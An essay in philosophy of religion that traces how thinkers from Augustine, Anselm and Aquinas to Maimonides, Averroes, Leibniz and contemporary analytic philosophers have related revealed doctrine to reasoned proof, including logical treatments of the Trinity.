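A newspaper prints a chess position with the caption "White to play and mate in three". A reader who met this position in her own game would probably make a sensible move and miss the win. But because she trusts the chess editor, she keeps looking until she finds it. She then no longer needs his word, because she can see that every reply by Black fails. If the caption is a misprint, though, she may waste the evening on it, or overlook one of Black's moves and think she has solved it.

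Someone who has accepted a revealed doctrine can use reason in much the same way, to look for an explanation of an answer she already has. *Lectures on St. Thomas Aquinas, Summa Contra Gentiles I* notes that faith may suggest arguments to philosophers that they would otherwise miss. Theologians have disagreed about whether such a search can end in a proof, as the chess reader's does, or only in a better understanding of why the doctrine makes sense.

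### Augustine and a verse of Isaiah

Augustine's motto for this use of reason was *crede ut intellegas*, "believe so that you may understand". He took it from a verse of Isaiah that he knew in an old Latin translation as "unless you believe, you will not understand". He first used the verse about 388, according to TeSelle's *Crede ut intellegas*. Cyprian, a third-century bishop of Carthage, had already quoted it to argue that Jews would not understand their own scriptures until they believed in Christ, in a passage that appears online as Bible Hub's *That the Jews could Understand Nothing of the Scriptures*.

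Isaiah was speaking to Ahaz, a king of Judah who was terrified of his enemies and wanted a foreign alliance. *Lumen Fidei*, an encyclical of Pope Francis, explains that in the Hebrew text Isaiah warns the king that he will not "be established" if he does not believe, punning on two forms of one verb. The Greek translators wrote "understand" instead, and the old Latin version followed them, so Isaiah himself was probably not talking about understanding. TeSelle mentions that the Greek translators may have had a different Hebrew reading, but not a better one.

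In *On Christian Doctrine*, which Logos Library publishes in English, Augustine notes that another translation has "abide" and says that only the original could settle which is literal. He finds a truth in each. Faith, he says, feeds people like milk in this life and leads them to a lasting sight of God.

The verse is therefore weak support for the motto, but Augustine also had arguments. In SermonIndex's *Sermon 43*, an English text of one of his sermons, he imagines an opponent who insists on understanding before believing. Augustine proposes the prophet Isaiah as judge, and Isaiah sides with him. He then admits that the opponent is partly right, because nobody in the congregation can believe his preaching without understanding what he is talking about. He concludes by telling them to understand his word so that they may believe, and to believe God's word so that they may understand.

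In a letter that TeSelle describes, Augustine added that a small amount of reason comes before faith, because it is reasonable to believe first when the subject is too great to grasp at once. A person must therefore understand the words and have some reason to believe them before she believes, and she looks for the reason why the doctrine is true afterward. In *Sermon LXXVI*, Augustine compares people who demand to see before they believe with someone who wants to go up and forgets the steps.

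He was less definite about when the understanding would come. TeSelle finds that he sometimes expects it in this life and sometimes only in the next. In *Super Boetium de Trinitate*, Aquinas quotes the same verse of Isaiah but holds that nobody in this life knows or understands the truths that everyone has to believe. Anselm hoped for more understanding in this life than Aquinas allowed.

### Anselm's search for a single argument

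In *Proslogium*, Anselm describes looking for a single argument that would prove God's existence by itself. He nearly gave up and tried to put the problem out of his mind, but it kept coming back, and one day, when he was worn out with resisting it, the answer came to him. His first title for the book was *Faith Seeking Understanding*. In the opening chapter, he prays that he does not expect to reach the heights of God, but longs to understand "in some degree" the truth that his heart already believes and loves. He adds that he does not try to understand in order to believe, but believes in order to understand.

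Anselm's argument starts from his belief that God is a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even a man who denies that God exists understands this phrase, so such a being exists at least in his mind. Suppose it existed only there. The man could then conceive of it as existing in reality too, which would be greater. But that would mean conceiving of something greater than the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, which is a contradiction. Anselm concludes that the being exists in reality.

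Gaunilo, a monk and contemporary of Anselm, replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Anselm answered that the reasoning works only for the greatest conceivable being, and philosophers still disagree about who was right. Anselm himself thought he had worked out by reason what he had first accepted on faith. After first presenting his argument, he thanked God that he now understood what he had formerly believed, so well that he could not fail to understand it even if he were unwilling to believe it.

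Aquinas rejected this argument, but he would not have objected to trying to prove that God exists, since he thought people could do so. The Incarnation is a much harder case, because Aquinas and most later theologians thought nobody could have discovered it without revelation, yet Anselm tried to show that it had to happen.

### Why God became man

Trotter (2022), in *Cur Deus Homo by Saint Anselm*, dates Anselm's *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man") to 1098. The book is a dialogue between Anselm and Boso, one of his monks. Boso says it would be wrong to discuss the deep things of the faith before believing them, and negligent not to try to understand them afterwards. He says nothing could shake his belief, even if he never understood it. But he offers to speak for unbelievers, because he thinks they and believers are looking for the same reasons, although for opposite motives.

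Anselm begins by arguing from symmetry that because a man's disobedience brought death, it was fitting that a man's obedience should restore life. Likewise, the devil conquered a man through the fruit of a tree, so it was right that a man should conquer the devil by suffering on one. Boso agrees that these symmetries are beautiful, but says unbelievers will think Anselm is painting on a cloud. A lasting picture needs a solid surface, so Anselm must first show that God had to act as Christians say he did.

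They therefore agree to argue as if nothing were known of Christ. They assume that God made human beings for a happiness they cannot reach in this life, that people must be free from sin to reach it, and that nobody gets through life without sinning. The argument that follows has six main steps:

1. People owe God the obedience of their whole will. To sin is to withhold it, and so to rob God of the honour due to him.
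2. God cannot simply overlook this. Either the sinner makes satisfaction, which means giving back what he took and something more for the insult, or God punishes him.
3. God will not let his purpose for the human race fail, as it would if he punished everyone. So somebody must make satisfaction.
4. Satisfaction for sin requires a gift greater than everything that exists apart from God, and only God can give that.
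5. The debt is a human one, so only a human being ought to pay it.
6. The payer must therefore be both God and a human being.

Boso objects to the fourth step by saying that people can offer God repentance, self-denial, generosity and obedience. Anselm answers that people already owe God all of these. A shop assistant who has stolen from the till can't repay her employer by turning up to work on time. Anselm then asks how serious even a very small sin is. If God told Boso not to look in a certain direction, would it be right for him to look if the whole universe would otherwise perish? Boso says no, not even to save an infinite number of worlds. Anselm concludes that only something worth more than all those worlds could make up for looking.

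The God-man, as Anselm calls him, must give God something more than obedience, which he already owes. Death is a penalty for sin, and he has not sinned, so he does not owe God his life. If he gives it up freely, he gives something of infinite value that nobody could have demanded. Such a gift deserves a reward, but he already has everything and has no debt for God to cancel. He may therefore pass the reward on to his human relatives, who need it.

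The central inference is valid. If only God can pay a debt, only a human being ought to pay it, and someone who both can and ought to pay it must do so, then the payer is both God and a human being. An opponent has to find a fault in the earlier steps.

### What Anselm means by "necessary"

Anselm promises proof by "absolute reasons", and Boso keeps asking him to show necessity. But they agree on an unusual standard for necessity. Neither will attribute to God anything even slightly unfitting, and any reason about God, however small, "has the force of necessity" unless a greater one outweighs it.

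This doesn't mean that something forces God to act. Anselm compares God to a man who promises a gift today and gives it tomorrow. The man must give it to avoid becoming a liar, but he made the promise freely, and the recipient owes him no less thanks. Similarly, we might say that an honest accountant cannot falsify the books, because although she could write any figure, she would never want to. If God is perfectly good and wise, he will not do anything unworthy of such a being.

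The weak point is the judgement that an act would be unworthy. That judgement is easy to make about an accountant, because everybody knows what her job is. Anselm makes it about God with great confidence. He argues, for example, that the Son had to be the one to become human, because if the Father had done so the Trinity would have contained two grandsons, with the Father as the grandson of Mary's parents and the Son as the grandson of Mary. Readers who find this odd but not impossible will wonder about his larger judgements too. Boso asked for something more solid than pictures, but when Anselm says that God could not fittingly overlook sin, he is still relying on a sense of what suits God.

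Anselm knows that his reasons might be faulty. He asks Boso to treat anything that higher authority does not confirm as only his opinion, even if he seems to have proved it, until God reveals more. He says he is wrong if he contradicts scripture. He also expects that wiser people will find better reasons, and that deeper ones will always remain hidden. So he is more certain of the conclusion than of his arguments for it, like a mathematician who looks for a new proof of an old theorem and will blame the proof if it fails.

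That attitude is sensible if the theorem is known to be true, but it prevents the search from serving as a test. If the chess reader were as loyal to her editor as Boso is to the Church, she would never conclude that the caption was a misprint, however long she spent on it. Boso openly tells Anselm that he has come to see the reason for his confidence, not to have doubts removed.

### Where a reader might disagree

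The second step is the easiest to reject. People often forgive injuries without asking for payment, and Boso points out that God commands them to. Anselm replies that punishment belongs to God alone, so God can forbid people to take revenge and still punish sinners himself. He also argues that if God forgave sin without payment or punishment, he would treat the guilty and the innocent alike and leave a disorder in the universe.

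The injury here is to God's honour, and Anselm himself says that nobody can really add to that honour or take anything from it. A creditor who has lost nothing seems free to cancel the debt. A judge who released every thief would certainly be a bad judge, but that is because he has other people's property to protect.

Boso also mentions the biblical promise that if a sinner turns from his sin and does what is right, God will forget what he has done. Anselm answers that the promise applies only to those who looked forward to Christ or who have believed in him since he came, and then reminds Boso that they have agreed to leave Christ out of the argument. At the end of the book, Boso says that Anselm has done enough to convince Jews and pagans by reason alone. A Jewish reader would be unlikely to agree, because she accepts the promise but has no reason to accept Anselm's restriction on it, which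 he takes from the faith he is supposed to be setting aside.

Anselm's later remarks on ignorance also cast doubt on his estimate of sin. Boso asks how Christ's death could win pardon even for the people who killed him, since killing him was the worst act imaginable. Anselm replies that they did not know who he was, and that ignorance greatly lessens guilt. But most people who do wrong have only a dim idea of God, or none. If ignorance can make the killing of Christ pardonable, it should also reduce the debt for ordinary sins, perhaps enough that people could repay some of them.

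Anselm must also explain how one person can pay for another's sins. A man's friend may pay his parking fine but may not serve his prison sentence. Boso says that any judge who condemned the innocent to free the guilty would deserve condemnation himself. Anselm has a better answer than many readers notice. He treats satisfaction and punishment as alternatives, so in his view God does not punish Christ in place of sinners. Christ makes a voluntary gift, and gifts, like money, can pass from one person to another. This works only if guilt is enough like a debt, and Anselm assumes that it is.

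The book still shows how the Incarnation could be reasonable for God to do, given certain beliefs about God, sin and heaven. The monks who asked Anselm to write it already accepted most of those beliefs.

### Three persons from perfect love

Richard of St Victor (d. 1173), prior of an abbey in Paris, was at least as ambitious about the Trinity. Aquinas quotes him in *Question 32* as sure that "not only probable explanations, but even necessary explanations" exist for any truth. In the third book of his *De Trinitate* he argues from love. God is perfectly good, and perfect goodness includes perfect charity, which is love for another. A perfect love must have an object that deserves it, and no creature deserves as much love as God can give. So there must be a second divine person, equal to the first.

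He argues for a third person on the grounds that two who love only each other fall short of the best kind of love, an argument Swinburne later took up. Parents who delight together in their child would be an everyday example of this better kind of love.

Richard later argues that there are no more than three divine persons by considering how a person can give and receive. One only gives, one both receives and gives, and one only receives. Someone who did neither would have no part in the love, so there are three possible roles. There would then be exactly three persons if only one could fill each role, which Richard also tries to prove. This is harder to show, because any number of persons could both receive and give, each receiving from one and giving to the next.

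Aquinas answered Richard twice. In his early commentary on the *Sentences* (*In 1 Sent. 3.1.4*, Aquinas Online), he says it is false that people can prove every truth, because they know first principles without proof. In the *Summa* he answers the related argument that infinite goodness must communicate itself infinitely, and so must produce another divine person. He replies that God already shows infinite goodness by creating things from nothing, and that each creature receives as much of it as it can. A world of finite creatures is therefore compatible with everything people can know by reason about God's goodness.

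### Proving and fitting

Aquinas compares such arguments with epicycles in a passage, published in English by CCEL, where he contrasts proving a principle with confirming one that people already accept. The mathematics of the astronomers' theory shows why he was cautious.

Greek astronomers knew that the seasons are unequal in length. In the second century BC, Hipparchus put spring at 94½ days and summer at 92½, together more than half the year. He could explain this by supposing that the sun moves steadily around a circle with a radius of 24 units, and that the earth is one unit from the centre. To find the sun, an astronomer starts at the earth, goes one unit in a fixed direction to the centre, and then goes 24 units in a direction that turns through the year.

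Or he could put the earth at the centre and let the sun ride on a small circle, an epicycle, of radius one. The centre of the small circle travels round the earth at a distance of 24, and the line from that centre to the sun always points the same way. To find the sun, the astronomer goes 24 units in the turning direction and then one unit in the fixed direction. He arrives at the same place, because the order of the steps makes no difference. Both theories give the same position for the sun on every day of the year, so he could not choose between them by measuring the seasons. Kepler eventually rejected both in favour of an earth that moves round the sun in an ellipse.

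Aquinas thought Richard's arguments were like this. If God is three persons, it makes sense that God's love is complete in itself, but a single divine person might explain everything people can observe just as well. He took the same view of the Incarnation. He held that God could have forgiven sin without any satisfaction and wronged nobody, as a man may overlook an offence against himself. God could also have restored the human race in many other ways. For Aquinas, the Incarnation was necessary only in the sense that a horse is necessary for a journey, as a much better way to get there but not the only one.

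An argument that merely fits a doctrine can still be some evidence for it. How much depends on whether a clever person could have found an equally good argument for a different doctrine. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, argued that there had to be exactly four Gospels because there are four regions of the world and four principal winds. If the Church had accepted five Gospels, somebody would surely have thought of the five senses or the five books of Moses. Reasons like these are too easy to find to count for much. Richard's argument is far better, but he too knew before he started what number he had to reach. This is one reason Aquinas warned that weak proofs make the faith ridiculous.

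### Three routes to a partial understanding

The First Vatican Council adopted a view close to Aquinas's in the fourth chapter of *Dei Filius* (available in English on IntraText). The Council names three routes to some understanding of the mysteries: natural analogies, the mysteries' connections with one another, and their connection with the final end of human beings. *Dei Filius IV*, an article on theological method, counts two routes because it treats the two kinds of connection as one.

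Augustine's most famous analogy for the Trinity is the human mind, which forms a thought of itself, as if speaking an inner word, and loves what it knows. The word and the love come from the mind but stay within it. Aquinas says he follows Augustine in this, in a passage available on Aquinas.cc. The comparison helps a believer see how something could come from God without being a separate God. But it also suggests that the Son is one activity of a single person, which the doctrine rules out.

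Athanasius, the fourth-century bishop who opposed Arius, reasoned from one mystery to another. Christians believe that Christ saves people by giving them a share in God's own life. Athanasius argued that a creature could not do this, because a creature has only a borrowed share in that life itself. Anyone who believes this about salvation therefore has a reason to believe that the Son is fully God. The argument has no force for someone who rejects both doctrines, but it shows an undecided Christian that if she gives up the Son's full divinity, she also loses this account of salvation.

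The third route starts from the purpose of human life. If the happiness of heaven consists in seeing God, and God is three persons, then people will see the Trinity there. That explains why God would tell them about it in advance, even though they can do little with the information now.

If the revelation is genuine, the connections between its mysteries help a believer to understand it. They do less to show a doubter that it is genuine, because the mysteries all rest on that same revelation and an invented story can also be consistent. Crossing answers in a crossword give the solver better reason for confidence because each answer also has its own clue, so an error usually shows up somewhere.

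### Reasons for the commandments

Jewish thinkers faced a similar question about actions, because God gave Israel laws as well as doctrines. Te Velde, in *Natural Reason in the Summa contra Gentiles*, describes Maimonides' *Guide* as a book for educated Jews who struggled to reconcile the law with Aristotle's philosophy. Anyone can see why God forbids murder and theft, but it is much less obvious why he forbids wearing wool and linen woven together or cooking meat in milk.

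In the third part of the *Guide*, Maimonides insists that every commandment has a useful purpose, even if nobody knows what it is. He says some people dislike giving reasons for the laws because they feel that a law with an intelligible purpose might have come from a human mind, and that only a pointless one is sure to be from God. He calls this a sickness of the soul and argues that it makes God less wise than human beings, who at least act with some aim. He also quotes Deuteronomy, in which Moses tells the Israelites that other nations will hear their statutes and call them wise, which nobody would do if the statutes had no purpose.

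But Maimonides does not look for a reason behind every detail. There is a reason for having sacrifices, he says, but none for offering seven lambs rather than eight. God had to choose some number, and if he had chosen eight, people would have asked why it wasn't seven. Maimonides thinks it is madness to look for the cause of such details. His warning also applies to Anselm, who works out why the saved must outnumber the fallen angels.

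Maimonides's particular explanations are guesses about history. He suggests that pagan priests wore wool and linen together, and that God allowed animal sacrifice because the Israelites were used to it and could not have given it up all at once. The rabbi Nachmanides, writing in the following century, objected that Abel and Noah offered sacrifices when there were no idolaters for them to copy. This criticism is useful because it tests the proposed reason against the rest of the revelation without challenging the commandment itself.

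Giving reasons for commandments carries a risk, because a person who knows the purpose of a rule may decide that it doesn't apply to him. The Talmud illustrates this with King Solomon. The Torah forbids a king to take many wives and explains that they might turn his heart away. Solomon was confident that his heart would not turn, so he took many wives, and they turned it away. Maimonides knew this story, and he continued to treat the commandments as binding whether or not anyone could explain them.

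### The answer before the sum

In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), Lessing compares revelation to schooling. A teacher gives a child nothing that the child could not eventually have worked out, but the child learns it sooner and more easily. In the same way, he says, God has told the human race important truths that it would otherwise have reached much later. Lessing calls the Old Testament humanity's first textbook and the New Testament its second. He adds that a textbook suits children of a certain age and harms them if the teacher keeps them at it for too long.

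Lessing says that God revealed the doctrines so that they could become truths of reason, which they were not at the time. He compares them to the answer that an arithmetic teacher tells his pupils before they do the sum. Suppose the teacher tells them that 17 times 23 is 391. A boy who gets 381 knows he has made a mistake, checks his work, and finds that he carried a one instead of a two. A boy who just copies 391 also has the right answer, but Lessing says that pupils like him would never learn to calculate.

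Lessing applies this approach to the Trinity. He suggests that God must have a complete idea of himself, and that the idea would not be complete unless it really existed, as God does. In that case God has a kind of double, whom people might well call his Son. The suggestion is ingenious, but it accounts for only two of the Trinity's three persons.

The First Vatican Council condemned this whole approach. In the canons of its *Decrees of Vat. Ecum. Council I*, it anathematises anyone who holds that revelation contains no true mysteries and that trained reason can demonstrate every dogma from natural principles. Lessing himself contradicts his opening claim later in the same work, when he asks whether a religion might lead people to better ideas about God that human reason would never have reached on its own.

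His comparison also works only if the teacher's answer is right. If the teacher misreads his own book and announces 381, the boy who correctly gets 391 will look for a mistake that isn't there, and if he trusts the teacher enough, he may convince himself that he made one. A more careful boy would check the sum another way, by subtracting 17 from 408, which is 17 times 24. When he got 391 again, he would have good reason to question the teacher's answer.

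## When a revealed truth seems to contradict reason

Suppose two numbers, *a* and *b*, are equal and neither is zero. Then *a*² = *ab*. Subtracting *b*² from both sides and factorising gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, and therefore 2 = 1.

A schoolgirl who reads this argument knows that it contains a mistake before she finds it, because she is much surer that 2 is not 1 than she is of any step in the argument. The mistake is cancelling *a* − *b*, which means dividing by zero. Aquinas thinks that a believer who meets an argument against her faith is in the same position, and knows that it contains a mistake even if she has not yet found it.

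### Truth cannot contradict truth

Aquinas defends this rule in the seventh chapter of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*. He argues that the basic principles of reason are true because people cannot even think them false, and that the teachings of the faith are true because God has confirmed them. Only a falsehood can contradict a truth, so the two can never conflict. He also compares God to an honest teacher, who teaches only what she believes to be true. God taught people the principles of reason by making human nature, so if he then revealed a doctrine that contradicted them, one of his teachings would be false.

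Aquinas concludes that no argument against the faith is a demonstration. Any such argument must be either merely probable or fallacious, so it can be answered. The believer therefore does not have to prove truths beyond reason. Two chapters later, Aquinas says that the aim with such truths is to refute an opponent's objections, not to convince him.

Someone might object that God cannot have become a man, because whatever becomes something else stops being what it was, as a burning log stops being wood. A theologian can reply that this is not always true. A woman who becomes a doctor does not stop being a woman, and Christians do not say that God's nature turned into a human one. This reply refutes the objection, but it does not show that the Incarnation happened or how it could have.

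The worry is that a person who follows this rule can never find out that she is wrong. The surer she was at the start, the more serious this is. Suppose she considers a doctrine and an argument against it separately, and thinks the doctrine 90 per cent likely to be true and the argument 80 per cent likely to be sound. Then she notices that they can't both be right. Either the doctrine is true and the argument is unsound, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the doctrine is false, which has a probability of 0.1. Her confidence in the doctrine should therefore fall to 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about 64 per cent. If she had started at 99.9 per cent, the same argument would have lowered her confidence only to 99.5. Aquinas says that faith is certain, and if she had started out certain, the argument would not have lowered her confidence at all.

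The schoolgirl refuses just as firmly to believe that 2 equals 1, and nobody objects because she can see that they differ, but the believer cannot see that her doctrine is true. A Muslim can also apply Aquinas's rule with equal confidence to every Christian argument against the Qur'an. People can therefore use the rule to work out what follows from a revelation they have already accepted, but not to decide whether to accept it.

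But if every objection contains a flaw, people who look for the flaws ought to find them. Aquinas begins each article of the *Summa Theologiae* with objections to his own view and answers them one at a time. A theologian who only replies that there must be a mistake somewhere is using the rule to avoid this work. The longer an objection goes unanswered, the more it ought to trouble her.

### Reading scripture to fit a proof

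Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), a judge in Córdoba whom Latin writers called Averroes, also held that truth does not oppose truth, but drew a different rule from it. In the *Decisive Treatise*, he argued that if a demonstration conflicts with the plain sense of scripture, scholars should read the passage figuratively. *Remarks on method in religious matters* (Taylor, 2015) interprets this as giving philosophical proof priority over literal reading wherever both address the same question.

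The Qur'an describes God as settling himself on a throne. If philosophers can prove that God has no body, then he does not sit, and the verse must mean something else, such as that he rules the world. Arabic speakers often use words this way, as English speakers do when they say a king lost his throne. Averroes expected that a reader who searched the rest of scripture would find other verses to support the figurative meaning.

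Aquinas would have agreed about the throne, because he too treated bodily words about God as metaphors. He and Averroes disagreed over harder cases, such as whether the world has always existed. Averroes accepted Aristotle's view that it has, and he pointed out that no verse of the Qur'an says that God was once alone with nothing. One verse even places God's throne on water before he made the heavens and the earth. Aquinas kept the Christian teaching that the world had a beginning and looked for the gap in Aristotle's argument. He concluded that nobody could prove either view.

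Averroes limited what people could reinterpret. He considered anyone who denied outright that God exists, that he sends prophets, or that there is life after death to be an unbeliever. He also thought scholars should not share their figurative readings with everybody. He held that demonstrations persuade a few people, debating arguments persuade others, and most people need images and stories. He cited a report in which a slave woman told Muhammad that God was in the sky, and Muhammad ordered her release because she was a believer. Averroes approved, reasoning that she could not have believed in a God she could not picture somewhere.

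Averroes compared the man who publishes figurative readings to someone who interferes with a doctor. The doctor has given the townspeople simple rules for keeping healthy. The other man tells them that the rules are not literally true and offers an explanation they cannot follow. They give up the rules and fall ill. Averroes therefore wanted figurative readings kept to technical books and blamed al-Ghazali for discussing them in works that anyone might pick up.

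This was considerate, but an ordinary believer who knew of the policy could never be sure which of her beliefs the learned privately rejected. Aquinas's farmer and his philosopher believe the same thing about God's existence, one on trust and the other by proof. On Averroes's account, the slave woman believes that God is in the sky, while the scholar knows that he is not and keeps quiet.

Averroes's rule also depends on the quality of the proofs. Hardly anyone today thinks Aristotle proved that the world is eternal, so people who reinterpreted scripture to fit his argument would have been adjusting it to a mistake. Aquinas's rule fails when the proof is sound and the believer has misread scripture. Neither rule is safe as a general policy, because either the proof or the interpretation may be the weaker of the two.

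### Whether anyone believed in two truths

A third possibility is to accept both the proof and the doctrine without revising either. Historians call this "double truth". In 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, accused scholars at the university of it, complaining that they spoke "as if there were two contrary truths", one for philosophy and one for the Catholic faith.

According to Giletti's *Double Truth* (2021), most historians think that nobody at the university held this view. The suspects were Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia, who taught Aristotle in the arts faculty. Boethius used Aristotle's distinction between what is true in a certain respect and what is true without qualification. A black box with a white patch is white in a certain respect, but nobody would simply call it white. In the same way, Boethius thought, "the world had no beginning" is true according to the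 principles of natural science, where every motion comes from an earlier one, but the Christian doctrine that the world began is true without qualification.

Similarly, a shopkeeper can say that her till contains £340 according to the ledger but actually contains £350, because her son put in a ten-pound note and forgot to write it down. She has not contradicted herself, since her first statement is about what the ledger implies. Siger was similarly careful. *Double Truth, Theory of* records that he said he was discussing natural things in a natural way and that people should hold to the faith wherever there was doubt.

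Giletti suggests that historians have defined the position too strictly, looking for someone who held two contradictory statements true in the same way and finding no one. If the bishop was objecting to pairing a philosophical truth with a contrary religious one, then Boethius did this, and possibly Siger did too. Landucci (2017), in *Alla ricerca della "doppia verità"*, dissents from the consensus more sharply. He traces it to a 1921 article by the French historian Étienne Gilson and observes that Gilson changed his mind about Siger in 1939, but that by then he was ignored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* reports Sheila Delany's view that separating faith from philosophy did more to give philosophers room to follow their arguments than to protect the faith.

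Much of this dispute is about what to call Boethius's position, but there is also a difficulty with the position itself. As in the example of the shopkeeper's till, a ledger that implies a false total contains an error or leaves something out. Likewise, if the principles of natural science really imply that the world had no beginning, and it did have one, then at least one of those principles is not true in every case. Boethius could accept this by saying that the principles hold only where God does not intervene. But he could not call them necessary truths and still deny what follows from them.

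Aquinas had made this point in 1270, in a treatise against philosophers who held that all human beings share one intellect. One of them, he complained, said that reason forced him to this conclusion but that he firmly held the opposite by faith. Aquinas replied that only a necessary truth can follow necessarily from true principles, and that the opposite of a necessary truth is impossible. The philosopher's position therefore implied that the faith teaches something impossible.

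### Three persons, one God and the logic of "is"

The objection to the Trinity is harder to dismiss than Aristotle's argument about the world, because it needs no theory of nature. It starts from four statements that a Christian who recites the *Athanasian Creed* accepts:

1. The Father is God.
2. The Son is God.
3. The Father is not the Son.
4. There is exactly one God.

Including the Holy Spirit adds more statements but doesn't change the problem. In the first statement, "is" might mean identity, as in "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens". Identity holds in both directions, and things identical with the same thing are identical with each other. If Twain is Clemens, and Clemens is the man who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, then Twain is that man. So if the Father is identical with God, and God is identical with the Son, then the Father is identical with the Son, which contradicts the third statement.

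Or "is God" might describe what someone is, as "is a dentist" does. The description then fits both the Father and the Son, and since they are not the same, it fits at least two. But the fourth statement says that it fits only one. In the same way, if Anna and Ben are both dentists and Anna is not Ben, the town can't have exactly one dentist.

Some defenders of the doctrine have replied that the rules of identity do not apply to God. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) thought this disastrous. Antognazza (2011) explains in *The Conformity of Faith with Reason in the "Discours Préliminaire"* that Leibniz considered it part of the foundation of all logic that things identical with a third thing are identical with each other. Suspending this rule for the Trinity would concede the case to the Socinians, a Christian movement that rejected the Trinity as irrational. Leibniz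 preferred to say that the word "God" changes its meaning, referring to a divine person in the first two statements and to the divine substance in the fourth.

Changing the meaning of "God" removes the contradiction, but it also implies that there are three Gods in the first sense of the word, which the creed forbids Christians to say. Leibniz still has to explain why three persons, each of whom is God, are not three Gods. Philosophers since the 1960s have looked for a better explanation.

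Peter Geach, a British Catholic, proposed that "the same" is always short for "the same something". The two *l*'s in "bell", for example, are the same letter of the alphabet but different marks on the page, so the question whether they are simply the same has no answer. If identity is always relative in this way, a Christian can say that the Father is the same God as the Son but not the same person. There is one God because anyone who is a God is the same God as the Father. The contradiction would return only if being the same God entailed being the same person, which a believer can deny. In 1988, Peter van Inwagen worked out a formal logic for such statements and showed that the doctrine of the Trinity is consistent within it.

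The trouble is that the two *l*'s are two things of one kind. Two cars of the same model are still two cars. If "the same God" works like "the same model", then there are three Gods of one type. Jeffrey Brower and Michael Rea offered a better comparison in 2005. A sculptor carves a block of marble into a figure that holds up a roof, making both a statue and a pillar. If rain wore away the features, it would destroy the statue but leave the pillar, so the statue is not the pillar. Yet a visitor who counted the objects holding up that corner of the roof would count one. This is a good reason to think that things can be one in one respect and several in another. But the statue and the pillar are one object because they share their marble, and God isn't made of any material. Brower and Rea put the divine nature in the marble's place, but much of the original puzzle was what it would mean for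 three persons to share a nature in the way that a statue and a pillar share marble.

James Anderson, in *Paradox in Christian Theology* (2007), agrees that the doctrine looks contradictory but argues that a Christian may reasonably believe it anyway. He thinks that some word in the four statements must have two meanings, but that human beings cannot say which word or what the meanings are. He argues that they should expect this because God is so unlike anything they know. Creatures who lived on a flat sheet and knew only flat shapes would think it contradictory to call one object both round and rectangular. Someone familiar with solid objects could tell them truthfully that a tin of soup is round from above and rectangular from the side, but they would not understand "from above".

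Tuggy, who classed such defenders as positive mysterians, replies that an apparent contradiction is a strong reason to think that at least one of the four statements is false. To outweigh it, the believer would need even stronger reasons for accepting all four as she understands them. Her reasons come from texts, which people often misread. If a trusted friend's letter seemed to say that he was in both Lisbon and Oslo on Tuesday night, she would naturally conclude that she had misunderstood it.

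Anderson's answer has another problem. Christians argued against Arius that God has no beginning, that the Son is God, and that the Son therefore has no beginning. This argument works only if "God" means the same thing in both places. If the word has a double meaning that nobody can state, nobody can tell which arguments it makes invalid. The flat creatures might reason that round things roll, that the tin is round, and that the tin will therefore roll. They couldn't know that whether it rolls depends on how it is standing.

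The American philosopher Jc Beall accepts the contradiction as real. In *The Contradictory Christ* (2021) he argues that Christ can change, because he is human, and cannot change, because he is divine, and that both statements are true. *Divine Contradiction* (2023) extends the approach to the Trinity. The standard objection is that anything follows from a contradiction. If Christ can change, then either Christ can change or the moon is made of cheese. But Christ cannot change, so the moon must be made of cheese. Beall rejects the last step because we can rule out the first alternative only if it is false and not also true, and here it is both. His logic therefore allows a theologian to accept one contradiction without having to accept every other claim.

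This works as logic, and it is more candid than saying that the contradiction will disappear in heaven. It also weakens the word "not". When the Council of Nicaea taught that the Son is not a creature, the bishops meant to exclude the view that he is one. If a statement and its denial can both be true, an Arian could accept the council's teaching and still keep his own. Beall can answer that people should accept contradictions only where they have very good reason to, but then anyone whose doctrine is contradictory can claim to have such a reason. Aquinas and Leibniz would have rejected this approach, since they relied on the principle that contradictories cannot both be true.

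Of the three, relative identity is the most useful to a believer, because it identifies exactly which step in the objection to reject. Rejecting that step means giving up an idea of sameness that people use everywhere else. If she finds that too much to give up, she must either accept Anderson's unknown ambiguity or re-examine the four statements.

### Bayle's triumph of faith

Pierre Bayle (1647–1706), a French Protestant exile in Rotterdam, held that the rational objections to the faith could not be answered, and that Christians should conclude that human reason is weak and believe anyway. Readers have never agreed on whether he was sincere. In his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, a learned abbé considers the rule that two things identical with a third are identical with each other. The rule seems as evident as anything can be, but the abbé argues that it is false if the Trinity is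 true. Bayle pressed the problem of evil even harder. He argued that a guardian who took his ward somewhere he knew she would come to harm could hardly defend himself by saying that he had only permitted it, and that God placed Eve where he knew the serpent would deceive her.

Leibniz replied in the *Theodicy* (1710), which opens with a *Preliminary Discourse* on faith and reason. He thought Bayle had confused four things a person can do with a mystery. To explain it is to say enough for the words to have meaning, usually by comparison with something familiar. To comprehend it is to understand how it comes about. To prove it is to derive it from reason alone. To uphold it is to answer objections. Christians can explain the mysteries a little and must be able to uphold them, but cannot comprehend or prove them.

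Antognazza quotes an ingenious argument by Bayle that the last distinction must fail. Reason cannot reach what is above it, Bayle says. But anyone who could use reason to answer every objection to the Trinity would have compared the doctrine with the principles of reason and found that they agree, so reason would have reached the doctrine. Lessing made much the same complaint in 1773, when he edited one of Leibniz's early defences of the Trinity.

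Leibniz answers that a person can refute an objection to a doctrine without understanding the doctrine, as long as they understand the objection. Similarly, a barrister may not know where her client was at noon. If the prosecution's case depends on his having caught the 11.15 train, she can answer it by showing that the train did not run that day, without learning where he was.

Leibniz also denied that a truth could face an unanswerable objection. An objection is an argument for the opposite conclusion, so one that nobody could possibly answer would be a proof. A doctrine that reason had disproved would be false, and God would not have revealed it. He said that celebrating such a defeat as the triumph of faith would be like lighting bonfires after losing a battle. The rule that truth cannot contradict truth can therefore count against a doctrine as well as for it, and Leibniz says so more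 openly than Aquinas does. In an early essay he even wrote that faith is compatible with "the fear of the opposite", which Aquinas said faith excludes.

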